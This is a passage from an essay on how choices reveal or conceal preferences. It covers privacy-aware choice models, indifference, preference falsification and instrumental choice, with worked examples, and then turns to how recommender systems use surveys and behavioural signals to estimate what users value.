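In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) formally model privacy as part of each option. A shopper knows that someone is watching and believes the observer will conclude that she prefers whatever she takes to everything else on the menu. Her preferences are therefore over pairs (x, B), where x is what she takes and B is the set of comparisons she reveals by taking it.

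One of their examples is a shopper who would like a simple camera. When the shop offers a simple, an intermediate and an advanced camera, she may buy the intermediate one to avoid revealing that she can't operate a complicated one.

Cummings and colleagues begin by assuming that the shopper always prefers to reveal less, and that her ranking of the cameras themselves does not depend on what the observer learns. Even with these assumptions, the model fits every possible set of choices, whatever strict ranking of the cameras we suppose she has. For example, she might like the advanced camera best even if she always buys the simple one.

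This happens because neither assumption settles any choice she faces. She reveals two comparisons whichever of three cameras she buys, so she can't reveal less by buying a different one. Two different purchases also never reveal the same thing, so the observer can always suppose that she bought one camera to avoid what she would have revealed by buying another. The result also holds if she thinks he knows that she cares about privacy.

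The observer's task is "hopeless", as Cummings and colleagues call it, only if he knows nothing about how much the person minds being watched. In the earlier numerical example, an observer who knew that being seen with option A was worth −8 to her could learn a good deal about her preferences if she chose it anyway.

To make the model testable, they add a stronger assumption, that each comparison she reveals has a fixed cost. If u(x) is the value of camera x itself and v(x, z) is the cost of revealing that she ranks x above z, then

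value of taking x = u(x) − the sum of v(x, z) over every z she turns down.

Suppose she values the simple camera at 10, the intermediate one at 7 and the advanced one at 4. She loses 1 if she reveals that she prefers the simple camera to the intermediate one, and 4 if she reveals that she prefers it to the advanced one. She also loses 1 if she reveals that she prefers the intermediate camera to the advanced one, but loses nothing by revealing a preference for a more complicated camera.

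| Menu | Simple | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, intermediate | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 | not offered |
| All three | 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4 |

She buys the simple camera from the first menu and the intermediate one from the second, which violates the weak axiom but fits the model. Her switch also implies that she minds revealing a preference for the simple camera over the advanced one more than she minds revealing a preference for the intermediate camera over the advanced one.

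Some sets of choices do not fit the model. Suppose the shop sometimes offers a phone instead of one of the two less advanced cameras. When it adds the advanced camera to a menu of two, she switches from the simple camera to the intermediate one, from the intermediate one to the phone, and from the phone to the simple camera. To fit the model, she would have to mind revealing that she prefers an item to the advanced camera more when the item is the simple camera than when it is the intermediate one, more for the intermediate one than for the phone, and more for the phone than for the simple camera, which is impossible. Choices without such a cycle may still not fit the model, and the complete test that Cummings and colleagues provide quickly becomes too large to use.

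An observer can test this version of the model without learning which camera she likes. If every menu contains two items, he could add 5 to both the value of the simple camera and the penalty for revealing that she prefers it to anything else, and the model would predict the same choices. Menus of different sizes help, because she incurs a penalty for each item she turns down. The model also covers only people who would rather hide their preferences, not those who buy an expensive camera to show it off.

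Even with privacy included in the options, the model has two separate rankings. One is of the cameras alone, and the other is of each camera together with what the shopper reveals by buying it. She likes the simple camera best in both rows of the table but buys it in only one.

### Indifference and other exceptions

Describing the options in more detail cannot give a strict preference to someone who is indifferent. Suppose a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup that are equally easy to reach. We could add that her tin was on the left and reached the shop a day earlier, but if she doesn't care about either fact, she is still indifferent between the tins. She has no most preferred tin, so the second premise does not apply to her. If her tin had been easier to reach, she might have preferred taking it to stretching for the other, but she would still have had no preference between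 the tins themselves.

Broome's principle gives the same result. If nothing about the tins could make it rational to prefer one, they count as a single outcome, and the shopper simply chose soup. Indifference is a bigger problem for the principle that Baccelli and Mongin favour. The coffee drinker who dislikes sugar but can't taste 50 grains of it has no preference between C₀ and C₅₀, or between C₅₀ and C₁₀₀. By that principle, C₀ and C₅₀ are the same outcome, and so are C₅₀ and C₁₀₀, but C₀ and C₁₀₀ are different outcomes because she prefers C₀. This is impossible, because if C₀ and C₁₀₀ are each the same as C₅₀, they must be the same as each other.

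The privacy model doesn't help either, because Cummings and colleagues assume that the shopper is never indifferent. Any strict preference between the tins would come from that assumption, not from her behaviour.

The second premise has other exceptions. If the student's friends secretly love the pop singer, she would have preferred the party where she played the singer's songs. She takes the best option only if we describe her options as she believes them to be. And a man who panics in a meeting and praises a plan he hates may think, even as he speaks, that it would be better to object. A defender can reply that the man preferred a moment's relief. But adding a motive like this whenever someone acts against their own judgement again makes the argument impossible to test.

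### What the word "preference" refers to

Even if none of these exceptions applies and the student at the party takes the package she prefers, her choice matches her preference in only one sense. Philosophers distinguish a total preference, which takes everything into account, from a partial preference, which concerns one aspect of the options. The student's total preference is for playing the rock band among friends who approve of it, but her partial preference, considering only the music, is for the singer. Her choice matches her total preference and diverges from her partial one. If her brother wants to buy her concert tickets for her birthday, he needs to know her partial preference.

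Partial preferences may not always exist before a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people construct total preferences when someone asks them to choose, and often think of their reasons afterwards. This is plausible for a diner choosing among six wines he has never tasted, but less so for the student, who plays the singer's songs at home every day.

Behaviourists reject the view that preferences are mental states that cause choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer write that "standard economics does not address mental processes", and Ken Binmore holds that preferences capture patterns in choices and do not cause them. Behaviourists can still record and predict that the student plays the singer when she is alone and the band when she has company, which is often all an economist needs. But if preferences are just patterns in choices, then choices match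 preferences by definition, and we learn nothing about the student by redescribing her preferences. Behaviourists would also have to explain her behaviour without saying that she hides what she prefers.

Hausman treats preferences as mental states, but he also holds that economists always mean total preferences, so he could agree that the student takes the package she prefers. The redescription argument therefore doesn't depend on behaviourism.

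Dietrich and List take a position between the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. As functionalists, they define a preference by the role it plays, for example in evaluating options and motivating actions. On their view, we should recognise whatever preferences our best theories require. If we need both private and public preferences to explain why an office suddenly turns against its weekly meeting, we have good reason to accept that people have both.

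Others think the dispute is mostly about method. Francesco Guala argues that how much psychology economists should use depends on what they are trying to explain. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh argue that economists often have good reasons to treat the causes of choice as a "black box" and model what people do without modelling why. A caterer ordering fruit for a hundred polite guests can ignore their reasons for choosing, but a host who wants to give one of them something she likes has to consider why she chooses what she does.

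### Whether falsification is a kind of instrumental choice

If the student plays the rock band only because of what her friends will think, she is both falsifying her preference and making an instrumental choice for the sake of her reputation. The same is true of many people who falsify their preferences, including those in Kuran's model who weigh their reputation against their integrity.

But people often choose instrumentally without falsifying anything, even when they are thinking of their reputation. A man who wears a suit to a job interview wants to make a good impression, but nobody concludes that he enjoys wearing suits. Falsification without a further end is rarer. Someone might praise a stranger's terrible singing out of embarrassment, with no thought of gain. If we counted relief from embarrassment as his end, we could also count watching a comedy for fun as a means to pleasure,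 and "instrumental" would no longer distinguish the comedy from the lecture.

The separate label is useful because it identifies how the choice is supposed to work. Watching the lecture helps a student pass whatever anyone infers about her tastes, but playing the band helps the other student only if her friends believe she likes it. If asked, the first student can admit that lectures bore her, while the second has a reason to lie. Falsifiers also put pressure on one another, as the colleagues who praised the weekly meeting did, whereas watching a lecture does not make it harder for classmates to say it was dull.

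### Two hard cases

A man listening to music alone skips a song that he enjoys but considers a guilty pleasure, so that the algorithm won't play it again. This is an instrumental choice, like those that participants described in the music-player experiment. To tell whether it is more than that, we need to know why he doesn't want to hear the song again.

He may skip the song just because he wants more variety, like the user who skips a cat video to keep her feed mixed. He may worry that it will come on when he has friends in the car. In that case, he is mainly censoring himself, though he is also falsifying a preference if he wants them to think he dislikes such songs. The algorithm isn't an audience in Kuran's sense, as long as he believes that only software records what he skips. If he would be ashamed of the song even if nobody found out, he is protecting his image of himself. Or he may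 know that one such song leads to an hour of them, and skip it to control his impulses. He would then be acting on his longer-term view, and it would be misleading to say that he really wants the song.

In the second case, a woman and her friend are choosing between a comedy and a thriller. She doesn't care which they watch, but her friend wants the comedy, so she agrees to it. She is indifferent between the films themselves, but she prefers an evening when her friend gets to watch the one he or she wants. If each film is worth 5 to her and her friend's enjoyment is worth 1, the comedy is worth 6. She has a reason for her choice, so she is not picking, and the choice is instrumental because its purpose is to please her friend. An observer using the small-improvement test could easily misread her choice. If he made the thriller better by 0.5, she would still choose the comedy, and he might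 conclude that she likes comedies more.

If she tells her friend that she doesn't mind, she conveys her indifference accurately. If she claims to be longing for the comedy, only because her friend gets annoyed with people who have no opinion, she is falsifying her preference, even though she gives up nothing by watching it. But if she trusts her friend's judgement of films, her friend's enthusiasm may convince her that she will enjoy the comedy more. She is then no longer indifferent, and choosing the comedy matches her preference.

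## Telling the three apart

The man who skips a song he enjoys may want variety, or he may be worried about what his friends would think. We could not tell which by watching him skip it again. An observer has to change the situation and see whether the choice changes too. The small-improvement test does this to check for indifference. Comparing private with observed choices tests for preference falsification, and removing the end that the choice serves tests for instrumental choice. An observer who doesn't know which of the three to expect needs to combine these tests.

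### What each change should do

Suppose someone takes A when she could have had B. A is listed first, other people can see her choice, and A helps her get something else she wants. The table shows what we should expect her to do if an observer changes only one of these facts.

| Why she takes A | B moves to the top or gains a small bonus | Nobody can see her choice | A no longer serves her end |
|---|---|---|---|
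| She is indifferent and takes whatever is on top | takes B | takes A | takes A |
| She likes B more but wants people to think she prefers A | takes A | takes B | takes A |
| She likes B more but wants what A leads to | takes A | takes A | takes B |
| She likes A more | takes A | takes A | takes A |

If she still takes A in private, the observer can rule out only the second row. He needs all three changes to reach the last row, and he reaches it only by elimination. Someone who takes A every time may like it more, but she may also be protecting her self-image, pursuing an end he hasn't thought of, or unable to rank A and B.

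### A worked example

Suppose 400 people choose between two videos. Video A is listed above video B, an audience is watching, and A will help with an exam. Everyone chooses A. Before anyone presses play, researchers randomly divide the 400 into four groups of 100 and offer the choice again. The first group faces the same choice, and all 100 take A again. The researchers list B above A for the second group, and 20 people switch to B. They let the third group choose in private, and 15 switch. They cancel the exam for the fourth group, and 25 switch.

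Because the groups are random, each result should hold roughly for all 400 people. The researchers conclude that 20% were indifferent, 15% were falsifying a preference and 25% were choosing instrumentally. That leaves

100 − 20 − 15 − 25 = 40

so 40% want A for itself. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that figure is about 14 percentage points either way.

The calculation assumes that indifferent people always take the top video. Suppose they take it only 70% of the time. The 20 people who switched when B moved to the top would then be 70% of the indifferent people, so about 29 people in every 100 are indifferent. About 9 of those 29 would switch to B on a second try even if nothing had changed, and the researchers would see these switches in the group that faced the same choice twice. They should subtract these 9 from the other two results, which leaves 6 people falsifying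 a preference and 16 choosing instrumentally. The share who want A for itself rises to 49%.

The calculation also assumes that each person has only one reason for taking A. Someone might like B more by 4 points, while the audience adds 5 points to the value of A and the exam adds another 5. She still takes A because of the exam if the researchers hide her choice, and because of the audience if they cancel the exam. She never switches, so they count her among the 40% who want A for itself. If 10 people in every 100 are like her, the true figure is 30%.

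Now suppose the audience and the exam add only 3 points each. She needs both reasons to take A, so she would switch if either disappeared, and the researchers count her twice. If 10 in every 100 people are like her, hiding the choice and cancelling the exam affect 15 + 25 − 10 = 30 different people instead of 40, and the true figure is 50%. With overlapping reasons, the true figure could be as low as 0% or as high as 75%.

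The researchers can settle this by adding a group for whom they put B on top, hide the choice and cancel the exam all at once. People who still take A want it for itself, unless some other influence explains their choice. To find out which reasons overlap, the researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination of the three changes (2 × 2 × 2).

### Asking people directly

A video site can reorder a list but can't cancel a student's exam. It can still ask viewers why they are watching. The student would readily explain that she has an exam, and participants in the music-player study willingly described songs they had "liked" only to get better recommendations.

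People can also be good at predicting their own reactions. *You Know What You Will Like* analyses forecasts from members of MovieLens, a film-rating site. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. For 551 of the 26,020 forecasts, the member rated the film at least a day later, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings. MovieLens's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34, and recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings reached between 0.54 and 0.59.

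The members' advantage had limits. When a member later rated two films differently, her forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, a difference that could be due to chance. The software did at least as well as members on a set of mostly old, popular films that they had rated earlier but now said they had not seen. Members also report both their forecasts and their ratings to the site, so someone who is embarrassed to enjoy romances could give them low marks both times.

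Surveys can also reach people whose behaviour reveals little. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) points out that many newsletter readers look only at the headlines. They may be satisfied with the selection even though they never click on an article.

But a survey can have the same problems it is supposed to solve. Someone who hides her taste from her friends may hide it from an interviewer too. If she thinks her answers will affect her recommendations, she may exaggerate, just as a jazz fan may skip a hit he enjoys. And if the survey requires a favourite, she has to name one even if she is indifferent.

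### Letting people say they have no preference

Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 find them equally good. A survey lists A first and makes everyone choose one. If 70% of the indifferent people tick the first answer, A gets 30 + 42 = 72 votes and B gets 10 + 18 = 28. Randomising the order changes the result to 60 against 40, which is fairer to B but still hides that most people are indifferent. If the survey includes a "no preference" option and people use it honestly, the result is 30 for A, 10 for B and 60 with no preference.

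*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey with an option of this kind. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, ask viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, and viewers can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The "Uncertain" option is meant to reduce the noise from forced answers.

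"Uncertain" could still mean that a viewer finds the video neither good nor bad, hasn't made up her mind, or doesn't want to say. A survey that compares two options could separate some of these cases by offering both "I like them equally" and "I can't decide" as answers, which the small-improvement test could then check.

### Hiding an answer in a total

Researchers can estimate how many people falsify a preference by comparing a direct question with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements are true of them. Suppose a streaming service wants to know how many subscribers enjoy a dating show that critics despise. It asks 1,000 subscribers directly, and 20% say they do. A second group of 1,000 subscribers sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and a third group of 1,000 sees the same four plus "I enjoy the dating show".

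If the averages are 1.90 and 2.25, about 35% of subscribers enjoy the show, but only 20% said so when the service asked them directly. About 15% of subscribers, or more than two in five of the show's fans, therefore enjoy it but deny it.

The total doesn't hide a subscriber's answer if all five statements are true of her. Answering "5" would reveal that she subscribes, so she may say "4" instead. To avoid this, researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. They also have to assume that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others.

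List experiments need many participants because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual totals typically vary by about 1 from the average, the margin of error on the 35% is about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the direct question. The service also can't use the result to personalise recommendations, but it does learn that the direct question understates the show's popularity.

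### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Platforms have far more behaviour to learn from than survey answers, but engineers have to decide how much a reply, for example, should count compared with a click. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to learn this from data. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden fact, V, which can be true or false, and try to estimate

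P(V is true | everything the user did).

They can't observe V, so they need what they call an anchor, one behaviour whose relationship to V they are prepared to assume. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on tweets they value.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the anchor helps. Suppose 2% of users who don't value a tweet press the button, and 0.2% of the people who reply to a tweet press it. Then 0.2 / 2 = 10% of the people who reply don't value the tweet, and the other 90% do. The engineers can therefore use the button to interpret replies, even though very few people press it.

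This goes wrong if the behaviour makes people more likely to press the button. Suppose 1.4% of the people who click on a tweet press "See less often". Using the 2% rate, the engineers would conclude that 70% of them don't value the tweet, so a click would count against it. But people often click to find out what a tweet is about before they reject it. If 4% of those who click and don't value the tweet go on to press the button, only 1.4 / 4 = 35% of clickers don't value it, and 65% do.

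Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their model to three days of Twitter notification data from millions of users. Before seeing any behaviour, they assumed a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. When the model did not include people's tendency to click or open a notification before pressing the button, a click lowered this probability to 32%. When it did, a click raised the probability to 65%, watching a video to 77% and replying to 93%.

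The order of these behaviours is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Milli and colleagues estimated how often people open notifications they value and ones they don't by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm selected. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones, and they describe this method as suitable only for a rough estimate. They judged the model by whether its results made sense and did not test whether it made users more satisfied.

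"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" does not use likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Both are instrumental choices. Pressing "See less often" on an enjoyable tweet to stop a feed from filling up with similar ones is also instrumental, and it breaks the assumption the whole model depends on, which is that people don't value the tweets they press the button on. The model also has no separate place for indifference, since V, the variable for whether someone values a tweet, can only be true or false. And it would treat a reply written to impress other people as a sign of value unless those who write such replies also tend to press the button.

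### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users said

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking against the answers of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

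Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones (p = 0.022). A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, so this is a very small difference. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets (p = 0.005). In Twitter's earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose what they saw.

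The survey removed several possible influences on behaviour at once. The tweets appeared in random order, so none benefited from its position. Followers couldn't see the answers, and the answers didn't affect what Twitter showed next. This makes the answers a useful comparison, but we can't tell which influence explains the difference between what people said and how much time they spent. Impulse could explain it too. Some people may also not have wanted to tell researchers that they enjoy angry tweets, and others may have been glad to read one such tweet without wanting more.

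Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by users' answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship was almost entirely due to fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. There were fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side.

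The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from. The results also describe Twitter before it became X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) has since reused the data, but it too studies the earlier platform.

### Predicting what people would say

Most people never answer a survey, so platforms increasingly use the answers they do get to predict everyone else's. Li and colleagues report that their questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of viewers respond, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, they train a separate part of the ranking model on the answers alone and use it to adjust the main part.

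Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict their answers, partly from the main system's predictions about behaviour. Viewers agreed with 63.2% of the matches this model identified, compared with 48.3% for the rules of thumb Meta had used before. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. All these figures come from Meta itself.

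Predicted answers cannot separate people who behave alike for different reasons. The student and the retired man both watch the lecture to the end. If 60% of such viewers say the lecture matches their interests, the model will give both a score of about 60%, although he would say yes and she would say no. It can do better only if their histories differ in some other way, for example if she watches lectures only before exams.

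The timing of the question also matters. Li and colleagues' questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so the user who immediately skips a cat video to keep her feed mixed can't report that she would have enjoyed it. Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more with the videos than usual and dissatisfied viewers less. This supports the questionnaire in general, but it can't show whether the answers are right when behaviour is misleading.

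Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, avoided the problem of timing by surveying people at random, whether they had watched or skipped a video. The researchers, who work at Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it.

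The answer to the third question raised the accuracy of predictions of whether someone would return the next day from 78% to 83%. The other two made no significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to the third question to rank videos. In a two-week experiment, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while presses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6%.

A platform that wants people to return has a reason to choose the third question, but that question isn't the best guide to what people value. Students who would prefer TikTok not to exist might truthfully say they are likely to come back, because they don't want to miss what their friends are posting. Asking whether a video was worth their time better captures their view of the app, but the answers didn't help predict whether users returned.

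Bakhshi and colleagues left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones, so the model learned nothing directly from people who said they didn't mind. The ranking does allow for some uncertainty by neither promoting nor demoting a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer is between 38% and 76%.

### Whether satisfying preferences can justify a recommender

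Even a platform that knew exactly what its users preferred would need a reason to think that satisfying those preferences was good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences to recommend items that are good for them. This description includes a moral justification, because it assumes that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the justification fails as it stands, because researchers have no coherent account of which preferences matter for welfare and still rely on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have discredited.

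Better measurement would not fully answer this objection. On the night before the exam, the student prefers the comedy for itself and the lecture for its results. The lecture is probably better for her that night, while the comedy is probably better on a free evening. An engineer who knew both preferences would still have to decide which one the site should satisfy. He would need a view about what is good for her, which her preferences alone don't settle.

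The best reply treats preferences as evidence about welfare and gives up the claim that satisfying them is good in itself. Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson have defended this approach in economics. In their view, when people are well informed, good at judging the matter and thinking of their own interests, their preferences are a good guide to what benefits them. A viewer choosing a film for herself on a free evening often meets these conditions, but the woman buying a dinosaur kit for her nephew doesn't, because she is thinking of his interests.

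If preferences are only evidence, a recommender should be more cautious when the evidence is weak. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that when a recommendation's benefit to the user is uncertain or probably negative, the system should either make no recommendation or suggest something less likely to leave her worse off. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she will click on a video. If she clicks, there is a 60% chance that she will be glad, which is worth 5 to her, and a 40% chance that she will regret it, which costs her 8. The expected value of a click is

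0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2

so the site should not recommend the video, however likely she is to click on it.

Calculations like this require estimates of how much people value things, and indifference can distort these too. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a system that uses prices to estimate how much shoppers benefit from products. The paper acknowledges that it relies on an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which doesn't always hold. According to the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

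Suppose a shopper is equally likely to buy tea or coffee, and the shop adds a second, identical packet of coffee. The axiom implies that she now has a one-in-three chance of buying each packet, so she buys tea less often. But if she is indifferent between the two coffees, she will still buy tea half the time and divide her coffee purchases between them. The strategic voter also violates the axiom.

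The reply therefore supports recommenders in some cases but doesn't justify how they work now, since most rank items for every user, even when they lack good evidence about what would benefit that user. It is also unclear what a feed should do when it has no good recommendation, because something still has to come first. In the Twitter study, users rated the most recent political tweets higher than the ones the algorithm selected, so Twitter could have shown the latest political tweets instead of ranking them. But the newest tweet would then have had the advantage of being on top, and the accounts that posted most often would have taken up most of the feed.
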